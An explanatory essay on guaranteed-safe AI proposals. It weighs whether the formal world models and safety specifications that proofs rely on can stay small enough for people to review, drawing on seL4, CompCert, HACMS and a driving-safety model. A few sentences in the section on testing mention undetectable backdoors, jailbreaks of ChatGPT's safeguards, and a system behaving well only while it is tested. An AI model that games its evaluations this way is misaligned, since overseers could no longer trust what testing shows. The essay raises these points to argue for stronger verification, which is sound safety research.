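# Formal world-model specifications for guaranteed-safe AI: can they stay small enough for people to review?

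## How a written model of the world is meant to make AI provably safe

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for AI systems with a mathematical guarantee about what they will do. Under these proposals, a developer deploys a system only after a computer program has checked a proof that the system meets a written safety requirement. The requirement concerns events in the world, such as injuries or blackouts, so the proof has to start from a written description of how the world behaves. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family and gave it a common definition; its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. The best-known attempt to put the idea into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded since 2024 and later redirected.

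The underlying technique is much older and comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science in which engineers state mathematically what a program or machine should do and then prove that it does. Chip designers use it routinely.

### A tank, a heater and a proof

A formal specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a system is supposed to do. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual procedure, in which an engineer gives a verification tool a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. The tool then reports whether the system satisfies the property. If it doesn't, the tool usually supplies a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property. If it does, some tools also supply a certificate.

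Take a water tank that must never get hotter than 80 degrees. A controller reads the temperature once a minute. If the reading is below 70 it runs the heater for the next minute, and otherwise it leaves the heater off. The specification takes one line: the temperature is at most 80 at all times. The model of the environment takes three:

- The water starts at 70 degrees or less.
- In a minute of heating it gains at most 5 degrees.
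- With the heater off it never gets warmer.

The second line allows any gain up to 5 degrees without assigning probabilities, and a proof has to cover every gain in that range. Computer scientists call such a model nondeterministic.

The proof works by establishing a stronger claim, that the water never goes above 75 degrees. The water starts at or below 75. If it is below 70, a minute of heating leaves it below 75. If it is between 70 and 75, the heater stays off and the water gets no warmer. So if the water is at or below 75 when a minute begins, it stays at or below 75 throughout that minute, and therefore throughout every later minute.

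The number 75 is a proof certificate, which is data that lets a simple program, called a proof checker, confirm a claim that was hard to establish. The checker makes only three comparisons. Every permitted starting temperature must be at or below 75, every forbidden temperature must be above it, and no single minute allowed by the model may take the water from at or below 75 to above it. The checker does not need information about how the number was found. For much harder systems, control engineers use the same kind of certificate, called a barrier certificate, which is a function whose value separates the states a system can reach from the forbidden ones. *Simulation Based Computation of Certificates for Safety of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2017) gives the formal definition and the result that a system with a barrier certificate has no counterexample.

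Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the proof can come from an untrusted person or machine. In George Necula's proof-carrying code (1997), whoever supplied a program also supplied a proof that it obeyed the user's safety policy, and the user checked the proof. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes adapting this scheme so that AI agents attach certificates to their proposed actions, and a bad certificate fails the check. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a checker for formal proofs in general needs a few hundred lines of human-written code.

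The check does not cover whether the four lines about the tank are true. *Parametric Systems* (2019) models a similar heater with an extra term for outside influences, and in that model an unheated object drifts towards the temperature of its surroundings. A tank in a burning building will pass 80 degrees even with the heater off, but the third line of the model rules this out by assumption. The proof also assumes that the sensor reads correctly and that the heater goes off when the controller switches it off, neither of which is stated in the four lines. The four lines and these two assumptions belong to the trusted base, which is everything the guarantee depends on that the proof does not establish.

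A reviewer of the tank therefore has to approve about six lines. These make up the full specification, which consists of the specification, the model, and every definition and assumption they depend on. If the owner replaced the simple controller with a neural network of a billion weights, finding a proof would become far harder, but the reviewer would still read the same six lines. Much of the appeal of guaranteed safe AI is that a more complex controller doesn't give people more to review.

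### Outputs and outcomes

Some useful properties need no model of the world. For example, "the controller leaves the heater off whenever the reading is 70 or more" concerns only the controller's input and output, so an engineer can prove it without modeling the water being heated. Adversarial robustness, the property that a tiny change to an image does not change a classifier's answer, also concerns only inputs and outputs.

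Whether "the tank stays below 80 degrees" holds depends on the heater, the water and the room as well as the controller's output. Without a description of them, the statement cannot be written formally, let alone proved. Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) describes the basic task as showing that a system M satisfies a property P, and notes that engineers often add an explicit environment E to state their assumptions when the system interacts with its surroundings. For ordinary software, the surroundings are mostly the computer, which people designed and documented. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) observes that AI systems, especially robots, work in environments that their designers know only partly.

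Physical safety always depends on outcomes, and so does most of what people would want from a chatbot. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on who receives it, what they do with it and many other facts about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a robust formal version of "never give harmful advice" would need a very detailed world model.

### The three components and Definition 3.1

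The framework has the same parts as the tank example, but each can be larger. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's surroundings respond to its actions. The safety specification states which outcomes, or which probabilities of outcomes, are acceptable. The verifier establishes, by proof or by a sound bound, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

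In the formal version, the AI system is a policy π, a rule that turns past observations and actions into a distribution over next actions. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A single distribution can express ordinary chance, but a set can also express Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can defend any particular probability. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the system avoids a given accident. The verifier computes or bounds that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

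"World model" usually means something else in machine learning, namely a trained network that predicts the consequences of actions. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveys the safety of such networks and warns that accurate prediction is not enough to show that they are safe. Dalrymple and colleagues place an uninspected trained simulator near the bottom of their grades of world model. They envision a model that is separate from the AI system and that people can audit. Two of the co-authors, Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, spent some time explaining this distinction to their interviewer in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. They said that the AI system may well have its own internal model of the world, but that the guarantee does not depend on it.

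Definition 3.1 of the paper then sets three conditions.

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which collective deliberation should ideally settle.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. A proof certificate counts, and so does a bound on the probability of failure or an estimate that provably converges as computing time grows.
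3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and where feasible it errs on the side of allowing too much.

The guarantee depends mostly on the third condition. Because that condition covers only "relevant" effects, the proposal doesn't require a complete world model. For the tank, the relevant effects are whatever changes the temperature of the water. But what is relevant depends on the specification, so a short specification can require a very long model. If it reads "no person comes to harm", the model has to include every way the system could hurt somebody.

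A world model can be shorter if it allows more behaviour than can really occur. "At most 5 degrees a minute" replaces a page of heat-transfer equations and stays true for every heater weaker than the limit. But a proof must then also cover behaviour that never occurs, so it may fail for a system that is safe. Seshia and colleagues report that this kind of loose modelling works for device drivers and for the protocols that keep a processor's memory consistent, where the boundary between system and environment is well defined. For a car in rush-hour traffic, they expect it to overwhelm the engineer with false alarms, and they doubt that anyone could even list all the variables to model.

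A model can also be wrong some of the time. Dalrymple and colleagues state that if it fails with probability at most ε in each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the tank's model has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in any given minute. Over a week, which is roughly 10,000 minutes, this lower bound drops to about 37 per cent. To keep it at 99 per cent for a year, the chance of failure would have to be below about one in 50 million per minute. The proof does not change the risk of the model failing.

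### Why tests are not enough

Developers already test AI systems before release and hire red teams, skilled people who try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues want that work to continue alongside other safety methods, but they argue that finding no problems doesn't support a firm numerical estimate of risk. OpenAI and its outside testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. In the extreme case, someone could give a network a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger.

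Testing can estimate a system's failure rate if conditions stay the same. For example, a self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble probably fails less than once per million miles under those conditions. But human drivers could start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. Powerful AI systems are likely to change their surroundings in a similar way. A system that can tell a test from real use could also behave well only during the test.

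*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of ARIA's programme, expresses the difference between testing and proof as two formulas. An evaluation samples the system's answers to a finite set Q of questions and checks that the share of unsafe ones is at most p. But people can use the system in endlessly many ways that Q doesn't cover, for instance by building it into larger programs that call it repeatedly. Dalrymple would prefer a statement that, for every C in an infinite family I of plausible starting conditions, the probability that events starting from C turn out unsafe is at most p. Sampling can't establish a claim about every member of an infinite family, but a proof can, as it did for every heating rate up to 5 degrees a minute.

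The proof still depends on the world model being accurate, much as testing depends on deployment resembling the test. Advocates of this approach concede this, but answer that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world. A world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so that regulators and the public can dispute them. They point to bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade in the 1870s, before better theory brought the rate below 0.4 per cent. Bridges are a favourable example, however, because an engineer can list the loads. An explicit assumption also helps only if somebody reads it and can notice if it is false.

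### The gatekeeper workflow

Dalrymple's thesis turns the framework into a workflow called gatekeeper, which lets an AI system act only after someone has proved that the system complies with a specification.

Dalrymple's plan begins with several copies of a frontier model, each adapted to a different task. One discusses risks and benefits with the people affected and drafts changes to the safety specification. Others draft changes to the world model based on published papers, raw data or conversations with scientists. Dalrymple wants these assistants to have roughly human-level ability and no more.

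The drafts are patches, small edits like those programmers submit to a shared code base, and a version control system records every change. People audit and review each patch before it takes effect. Together, the accepted patches make up the full specification, including the mathematical description of I.

The next step is to train the system that will do the actual work, such as balancing an electricity grid. A process similar to reinforcement learning trains it to perform well and to be easy to verify, while another AI system searches for a proof that it meets the specification. If the search finds a situation in which the system would fail, the trainers can use that situation as new training data. If the search succeeds, it produces a proof certificate. These AI systems can be far more capable than any human, because checking the certificate doesn't require trusting them.

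A formally verified proof checker then examines the certificate. The system goes into use only if the checker accepts the certificate and the stakeholders decide that the benefits exceed the risks. Once it is in use, monitors compare incoming data with the world model and raise an alarm if the two diverge. The thesis also describes a variant for systems too complicated to prove safe in advance. In this variant, a fast verifier checks each action just before the system takes it. If the check fails or runs out of time, control passes to a simpler backup, which the previous check has already shown can restore a safe state.

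People do not have to read the proof in this procedure. Dalrymple and colleagues put a proof concise enough for humans to follow at the top of their scale of verifiers, but note in a footnote that formal proofs don't need to be this readable, because understanding the checker is enough. They make no such exception for the model and the specification. A checker will accept a valid proof based on a false model, and no later step is sure to catch the mistake before it does damage. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of the thesis, Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the proving, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which humans must understand and audit carefully.

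World models and safety specifications may not be short. In the podcast, Goldhaber gives the rule that a self-driving car must not cross a double yellow line, but immediately has to add an exception for a person standing in the road. The 2024 thesis quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who called the complexity of the outside world "endless", and it also requires teams of humans to audit models of that world. How long can a world model and a safety specification become before the people who approve them can no longer tell whether they are right?

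## What people must still read, and how long it is in verified software

Security engineers thought about reviewable size long before anyone proposed guaranteed safe AI. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gave eight design principles for protection mechanisms, the parts of a computer system that stop one user from reading or changing another's data. The first principle, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design as simple and small as possible. Most software bugs eventually show up in ordinary use, but a bug that allows unauthorized access to someone's files may not, because ordinary users never try to get such access. Engineers therefore have to look for these bugs by reading the software line by line, and they can only do that if there isn't much of it.

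For decades engineers applied this advice mainly to code, for example by moving as much as they could out of the kernel, the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware. With machine-checked proof, the text that has to be small is no longer the code.

### From the program to the specification

CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language, shows how proving a simple checker correct can replace proving harder code correct. A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions that a processor can run. One of its jobs is to assign the program's many variables to the processor's few registers, its fastest storage, so that two variables in use at the same time never share one. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), Leroy reports that the search method he used for this is difficult to prove correct. He left the search unverified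 and instead wrote a simple checker and proved it correct. The checker tests each proposed assignment against three conditions and stops the compilation if any of them fails, so bugs in the search cannot let a faulty assignment through.

Guaranteed safe AI would extend this division of labour to nearly everything. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and plans for proofs that may be several orders of magnitude larger than any so far.

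The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, reached the same view from experience. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions instead, because those are much more likely to cause problems. So economy of mechanism still applies, but the text that has to stay small is now the full specification.

### Four measures of size

"Small" can mean several things here, and they need separate measures:

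- the length of the top formula, the statement that the proof establishes;
- the length of every definition that the formula rests on;
- the number of assumptions about the world;
- the effort a reviewer needs to understand all of this and judge whether it is right.

Suppose a survey drone has to stay inside a permitted zone along a coast. The top formula, which requires the drone's position to be inside the zone at every moment, takes one line. The zone is a list of 400 corner points. Defining "inside" takes perhaps ten lines, for a test that draws a line outwards from the drone and counts how often it crosses the boundary. There are three assumptions: the satellite fix is never wrong by more than 5 metres, the wind never exceeds 15 metres a second, and the motors respond within half a second.

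The 400 corner points make up about 97 per cent of this text but are the easiest part to approve, because a reviewer can check them in a few minutes by plotting them on a map. The ten lines defining "inside" take longer. The reviewer has to check whether a drone exactly on the boundary counts as inside, and whether the test still works if the zone has a hole in it, for instance around a lighthouse. The wind assumption is the hardest part to approve even though it contains a single number, because settling whether it's true could take years of weather records.

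Shortening one part of the specification can also lengthen another part or make the specification impossible to prove. If the owner drops the wind assumption and the model allows any wind, no proof exists, because a strong enough gale will carry any drone out of the zone. If the owner replaces the 400 points with "the area the regulator permits", the text gets shorter, but somebody still has to define that area. The top formula also has a gap, because a drone that stays on the ground inside the zone satisfies it. To require that the drone photographs the coast, the owner would need to define what counts as a photograph of the coast.

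Published accounts of verified software mostly give the lengths of the program and the proof, but a reviewer has to read the specification instead. Separating it from the rest takes some work for each system.

### The seL4 microkernel

A microkernel is a kernel with only the functions that need full access to the hardware. It keeps programs out of one another's memory and passes messages between them. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) formally proved that a microkernel was functionally correct, meaning that it always follows its specification. They believed this was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which gives instructions directly to the processor.

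The theorem is a single short statement, "M_C refines M_A", where M_C is the C program and M_A is the abstract specification. This means that whenever the C program can take a step, the abstract specification allows a corresponding step.

Most of what a reviewer has to read is in M_A, the abstract specification, which describes what each request to the kernel does but not how the kernel does it. For example, it gives a simple condition for choosing which program thread runs next. An intermediate version, which the team generated from a prototype, replaces the condition with a search through queues ordered by priority. The C program also has to keep those queues correct as threads come and go.

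The abstract specification takes 4,900 lines in the language of Isabelle, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. The C program takes 15,000 lines in the same language, so the specification is about a third as long. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, compares the 200,000-line proof to a half-metre stack of about 3,500 printed pages. At the same number of lines per page, the specification would fill 86 pages. Reviewers can skip the 13,000-line intermediate version and the more than 150 invariants, which are statements about the kernel's data that the team proved stay true while the kernel runs.

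An expert could feasibly read 86 pages, though the public hardly could. The team wrote them in about four person-months. The proof took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into languages, tools and libraries that other projects could reuse.

Line counts are a poor guide even to proof effort. The team once added a new kind of permission, which a program could use once to reply to a message. The addition changed less than 5 per cent of the code but broke several properties that the rest of the kernel relied on. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17 per cent of the original proof effort. By contrast, a new system call that combined some existing calls took less than a week to re-verify.

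Besides M_A, the theorem rests on a formal model of C and a model of the kernel's surroundings. The model of the surroundings is very short because it allows almost anything. User programs may change any memory they can access, in any way, so the proof covers malicious programs too. The kernel reaches the hardware through sixteen functions, and the model lets most of them change their part of the machine arbitrarily. A nondeterministic model this loose would make most proofs about the physical world impossible, just as unlimited wind did for the drone. It works for seL4 because the theorem concerns only the kernel's own data and responses, and the hardware stops user programs from reaching those directly.

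#### What the seL4 proof assumes

The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler was correct. On some types of processor, an automatic check of the compiled program has since removed that assumption. According to the seL4 project, these remain:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of assembly code are correct on Arm processors, with a similar amount on others.
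- About 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel correctly and put it into a proper initial state.
- The assembly code manages the processor's caches properly. Caches are small, fast copies of parts of memory.
- The kernel's own memory accesses behave in a standard way. The team proved the conditions it thought necessary for this, but the proof doesn't force the list of conditions to be complete.
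- No device that can write to memory directly, bypassing the processor, overwrites the kernel.

The last item fits on one line, but it can create a lot of work. Many disk and network devices write directly to memory, and the seL4 project says engineers must formally verify each such device's driver for the kernel's guarantee to hold.

A separate proof shows that seL4 can keep one program's secrets from another, but it covers only the channels in the model, which leaves out timing. A program can sometimes work out what another has been doing by timing its own memory accesses. Sison (2026) describes tests of one x86 and two Arm platforms. All three lacked instructions for clearing many of the small memories inside the processor core, and software alone could not close some of their timing channels. Work to add timing to the seL4 proofs continues, but chip makers would have to add the missing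 instructions.

#### Errors in the specification itself

Klein and colleagues made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the intermediate one before they finished the first half of the proof, which connects the two. About half of the changes related to bugs in the algorithms or design, and the rest made the proof easier. The abstract specification needed this many changes even though it was only 4,900 lines long and written by specialists. The proof exposed the bugs because it compared two detailed descriptions of the same kernel, so it would have missed a mistake that appeared in both.

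Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a cynic might say the proof only shows that the program has the same bugs as its specification. They answer that the specification is shorter and uses simpler concepts, and that whole classes of bugs, such as following an invalid pointer, can't occur.

They also suggest writing an even more abstract specification that contains only what matters for a given property, such as who may access what. The seL4 project later proved that its specification implies strong security properties of this kind. A reviewer who cares only about security can start from those properties, which involve far fewer details than the effects of every system call. The reviewer still needs to check the definitions behind them, and the project warns that users may expect things of the kernel that no proof yet covers.

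### The CompCert compiler

CompCert has a much simpler job to specify. Leroy's theorem says that, if the compiler turns a source program S into machine code C, and S runs with behaviour B without going wrong, then C also has behaviour B. In his notation, with Comp for the compiler and ⇓ for "runs with behaviour":

For all S, C and B ∉ Wrong: Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B together imply C ⇓ B.

A behaviour records whether the program finishes and everything it sends to or receives from the outside world. "Going wrong" covers operations such as reading past the end of an array. Leroy (2011) describes compilers as "complicated programs with a simple specification" in his talk *Verifying a compiler*.

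This formula has the same gap as the drone's. Leroy points out that a compiler could satisfy it by rejecting every program. He leaves usefulness to testing and wants the proof to guarantee only that the compiler never silently produces wrong code.

The simple formula also depends on long definitions. "S ⇓ B" has no meaning until somebody has defined what every construct in C does, and the definition of Clight, the large subset of C that CompCert accepts, takes 1,100 lines. The machine language needs a definition too. CompCert passes through eight intermediate languages between Clight and the machine language, each defined in 300 to 600 lines. A reviewer can skip those definitions because they drop out when the proofs for the separate stages are combined, just as B drops out when A = B and B = C are combined to give A = C. Another 10,000 lines support all the stages, and a reviewer would have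 to pick out the definitions of memory and machine arithmetic among them.

The whole CompCert development had 42,000 lines in Coq, another proof assistant, and took about three person-years. According to Leroy, 14 per cent of it defines the compiler's algorithms, 10 per cent defines the languages and 76 per cent is proof. By 2018, according to Portland State University's *Formal Verification of Compilers*, CompCert had grown to about 100,000 lines and six person-years of work.

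For comparison, the table gives the 2009 figures for both systems from Klein and colleagues, Trustworthy Systems and Leroy.

| | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 8,700 lines of C, of which 7,500 verified | about 5,900 lines of Coq |
| Top formula | one line | one line |
| Definitions to review | 4,900-line abstract specification, model of C, machine model | 1,100 lines for Clight, plus the machine language, memory and arithmetic |
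| Proof | 200,000 lines, with libraries | about 32,000 lines |
| Total effort | about 25 person-years | about 3 person-years |

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, give two reasons for the difference in effort between verifying compilers and verifying microkernels. First, compilers work in stages that people can verify one at a time, whereas the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another. Second, nobody can say concisely what a correct microkernel does. A compiler's specification only has to require that the machine code do what the source program defines. Most AI systems have no equivalent of that source program. An AI that balances an electricity grid, for example, has no source program that defines what balancing means.

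AI provers could make the items in the last two rows of the table much easier to produce. Ammann notes in the thesis that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, and bets that AI tools will change this. People would still have to review the 4,900 lines and the 1,100 lines.

Leroy lists four things that a user of the 2009 compiler still had to trust: the definitions of the two languages; the parser, assembler and linker, which he hadn't verified; the software that turned his Coq text into a running program; and Coq itself. He worried least about Coq and found the definitions perhaps the most delicate. To check that these 1,100 lines of logic agree with the C standard and with what programmers expect, he suggested expert review, tests on an executable version, and proofs that they agree with independently written definitions. He thought review could give reasonable confidence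 because the definitions were small relative to the compiler.

### Where the bugs turned up

Two studies went looking for bugs in software that already had a proof, which makes them useful evidence about where a guarantee fails.

In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and two colleagues published a test of C compilers using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to provoke compiler errors. Fisher and colleagues report that the tests found 325 bugs in various compilers, including CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in its front end, which Leroy had not verified, and in its model of the hardware, both part of the trusted base. The testers used about six years of processor time looking for wrong-code errors in the verified middle of the compiler and found none, though every other compiler they tested had bugs in that part. Leroy's team later repaired and verified the front end.

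This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the field offers, since all the compilers did the same job and faced the same kind of test. It supports the claim that proof removes the errors it covers. It also shows that experts can write an incorrect model even of a processor documented in a manual.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three formally verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that must agree with one another over an unreliable network. The researchers found 16 bugs through code review and testing. Many were serious enough to crash servers, give clients wrong results or invalidate the verification guarantee.

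Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system safety mailing list, quotes the paper on where these bugs occurred. They were where verified components met everything else, in the specification, in auxiliary tools and in the shim layer, which is unverified code that connects the proven part to its surroundings. The team found none in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, although it searched specifically for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the work.

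*Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT course notes on the paper, observes that a specification may promise too little or too much. For example, it may not guarantee that a request takes effect at most once. A bank's server could then pay twice when the network duplicates a withdrawal request, and still be proved correct.

As in the CompCert study, the sixteen bugs were in the parts that people had to get right without a proof. They can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the researchers chose three research systems and searched for errors by hand. The study also doesn't show whether verified systems have fewer bugs overall, since it had no unverified systems for comparison.

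Proof also catches many errors during development. Students using the seL4 kernel and engineers porting it to another processor had found 16 defects in the C code before work on the second half of the proof began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or forgotten updates, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. None came from a flawed algorithm, because the team had already dealt with those in the first half.

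### Do most systems have a specification at all?

The software discussed so far is all software whose correct behaviour somebody managed to write down. Mike Dodds of the verification company Galois thinks this is unusual. His 2025 essay *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that for most systems no precise and coherent specification can be written, however much money is available. He suggests, half in jest, that humanity could verify the widely used compiler GCC for less than the cost of a run of Marvel films, but that nobody could formally specify a web browser.

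According to Dodds, useful formal specifications are mathematically clean and easy to reason about. They describe a system with a clear boundary, and they don't change much when the system does. The people who design and use the system agree on them. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels naturally have specifications like this, and these systems are also the famous successes of formal verification. Dodds calls them a "tiny and very unrepresentative niche".

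Dodds's best evidence is Galois's attempt to formalise the PDF format. This should have been an easy case, because PDF has a maintained standard, a huge stock of example files and many programs that read it. Galois spent several years on the work in a project for DARPA, the US military's research agency, and worked closely with the association that maintains the standard. The resulting specification neither matched what real PDF readers do nor settled what they should do. When a file breaks the standard, PDF readers try to repair it so that the user can still open it, and each does this slightly differently. Dodds says that most files in a large collection were neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

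He has met the same difficulty with clients. When asked for a specification, one client might provide two slides, while another might provide 7,000 pages of loosely structured requirements. When Galois finds that a system contradicts such a document, the client may reply that the difference doesn't matter, or that the team changed that part six months ago. When he asks whether the system should allow some unusual behaviour, clients often have no answer because they had never considered the situation.

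Dodds argues from experience and presents his argument partly as a hypothesis. He also concedes that the boundary of what is easy to specify can move, since compilers and microkernels are easy to specify today only because of half a century of work on specification languages. His argument still bears directly on a programme that expects AI to supply proofs, because he predicts that if proofs become easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck.

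DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, or HACMS, is a good test of this view. Its researchers tried to protect whole vehicles from remote attack, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough for two pilots. Neither is on Dodds's list of naturally specifiable systems. At the start of the programme, a red team of professional attackers had six weeks with each vehicle, its source code and its documents. They found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They could cut off the quadcopter's legitimate operator during flight and take control.

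The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, which came to about 80,000 lines. According to Fisher and colleagues, they proved three properties of the whole system:

- It is memory safe, so an attacker cannot use errors such as writing past the end of an array.
- It ignores any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- Any valid message that reaches it will eventually affect the motor controller.

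After another six weeks with full access to the code, the red team could not break in. In the next phase the researchers put seL4 on the quadcopter's mission computer and divided the computer into two partitions, one for the verified code and one for Linux with an unverified camera application. The red team started with full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. During a flight test they destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. The researchers configured the Little Bird similarly, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

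These results count against one possible reading of Dodds, that verification has little to offer outside its niche. The researchers got a useful guarantee for an 80,000-line system by specifying a few properties that each fit in a sentence. They didn't have to define good flying, and the partition let them leave Linux's behavior unspecified. Fisher and colleagues list a web browser, Quark, among eight verified systems. It needed only 5,500 lines of code and proof and half a person-year, because its developers verified a thin layer that controls what the rest of the browser can access. They therefore didn't have to specify the browser's full behavior.

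Dodds can accept all of this, since he allows that most systems have some core behaviour that obeys a formal specification. His example is the Rust programming language, whose compiler guarantees that a safe program makes no memory errors, whatever else it does. HACMS shows how valuable such a core can be, but the researchers never tried to specify the behaviour outside it in full, so the project doesn't show that a specification can cover that behaviour.

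The security evidence has limits too. The attackers had no physical access to the vehicles, the programme assumed correct hardware, and jamming the radio link could still stop messages from arriving. Six weeks without a break-in is a strong test result, but it doesn't prove that the vehicles are secure. The account also comes from Tufts University and from DARPA, which paid for the work. ARIA's thesis cites HACMS to support its turn towards cybersecurity, where properties of this kind are common.

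In the last phase of HACMS, the researchers added geofencing, a monitor that overrides other commands to keep an aircraft within a set area, and proved that the software for the Little Bird helicopter was functionally correct. In the final demonstration, neither a disloyal maintenance worker loading malware nor an infected camera could make the helicopter leave its zone. A proof about the program can establish that it compares the helicopter's position with the boundary and issues the right command in time. Whether the helicopter then stays inside also depends on its speed, its turning circle and the wind, so proving that it does requires a model of how it flies.

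## Keeping a model of a physical system short

A model of how a helicopter flies could include so much detail, down to the airflow around each rotor blade, that nobody could review it. But a proof that the helicopter stays inside its zone may need only an upper limit on how far it can travel before it completes a turn, and that limit fits on one line. Engineers have several techniques for replacing detail with such limits while keeping the proof valid.

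### Leaving out detail

A sound abstraction is a simplified model that allows everything the detailed system could do. The model of the water tank had a single temperature, but real water is hotter near the heater. A more detailed model might divide the water into 10,000 cells, each with its own temperature. To reduce this to the short model, an engineer replaces the 10,000 temperatures with the highest one and proves that a minute of heating never raises it by more than 5 degrees. Every run of the detailed model then matches some run of the short one, so a proof that the short model stays below 80 degrees also holds for the detailed model.

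Capucci and Myers (2026) state this as a general rule in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. Let σ map each state of the detailed system to a state of the simpler one, in a way that agrees with how both systems change. If a certificate shows that the simpler system is safe, the detailed system is safe too, and a detailed state s counts as safe whenever σ(s) does. In the tank, σ gives the highest temperature.

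The seL4 theorem is a result of this kind, since it shows that the abstract specification leaves out nothing the C program can do. This could be proved because the specification and the program were both formal texts. A proof can also show that the tank's short model allows everything the 10,000-cell model can do, but it can't show that either model matches the real water. Somebody has to measure whether a minute of heating ever adds more than 5 degrees. The short model still helps the reviewer a lot, because one limit is much easier to test than 10,000 equations.

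An accurate simulator is not a sound abstraction. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, explains why. Suppose a simulator predicts the accident rate of one driving program almost perfectly. Engineers then change the program, and very occasionally the new version makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator's accuracy with the old program is no evidence that its simulated drivers react to this manoeuvre as real ones do. The paper concludes that validating the simulator is as hard as validating the driving program.

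### Other drivers and rare failures

A nondeterministic model, like the tank's, only limits what can happen. A driving model can therefore assume that the car in front never brakes harder than 8 m/s², without describing why or how often drivers brake, or how they react when confused. A proof can often cover every way of braking within that limit by finding the worst one.

Limits of this kind don't help with events that could happen at any time but rarely do, such as the tank's temperature sensor sticking. Nobody can prove the tank safe if the model simply allows the sensor to stick, but if the model gives an exact probability, somebody has to defend that number. A compromise is to use a set of probabilities. For example, the model might assume that a working sensor sticks on any given day with probability at most 1 in 1,000, and that a technician finds and repairs a stuck sensor by the next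 day with probability at least 9 in 10. If the sensor isn't repaired by then, the tank overheats.

To bound the risk, let W(n) and S(n) be the highest possible probabilities of overheating within n days, starting with a working or a stuck sensor. Both are zero for n = 0. For longer periods, taking the worst permitted probability at each step gives:

W(n) = 0.999 × W(n − 1) + 0.001 × S(n − 1)

S(n) = 0.1 + 0.9 × W(n − 1)

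Over a year this gives a risk of at most about 3.6 per cent. The reviewer only has to approve two limits and doesn't need a theory of why sensors stick. But whatever happened before, the limits have to hold every day, including public holidays when the technician is away.

An imprecise reachability probability is a range for the probability that a system will end up in a given state. ARIA's *Compositional World Modelling TA1.1 Theory Programme Discussion Report* (2024) names this as the most critical feature for the programme's models to represent. The report leaves open which mathematical structure could combine such probabilities as neatly as existing structures combine plain statements about what can happen.

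### The safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model of driving by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, requires that a car never cause an accident. It doesn't require that the car never be in a collision, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop its neighbours from swerving into it, and the only way to avoid such positions is to stay parked. RSS is one interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A careful driver makes reasonable assumptions about how badly other people might drive, and RSS expresses those assumptions as numbers.

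In the simplest case, two cars drive along a single lane and neither reverses. The rear car must stay far enough back to avoid hitting the front car if the front car suddenly brakes. Four numbers limit what the cars can do:

- ρ is the rear car's reaction time.
- a is the most it accelerates during that time.
- b_min is the least it brakes afterwards.
- b_max is the most the front car brakes.

A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate b takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels a distance of v²/(2b). In the worst case, the front car, at speed v_f, brakes at b_max, the hardest rate the model allows, and travels v_f²/(2b_max) before stopping.

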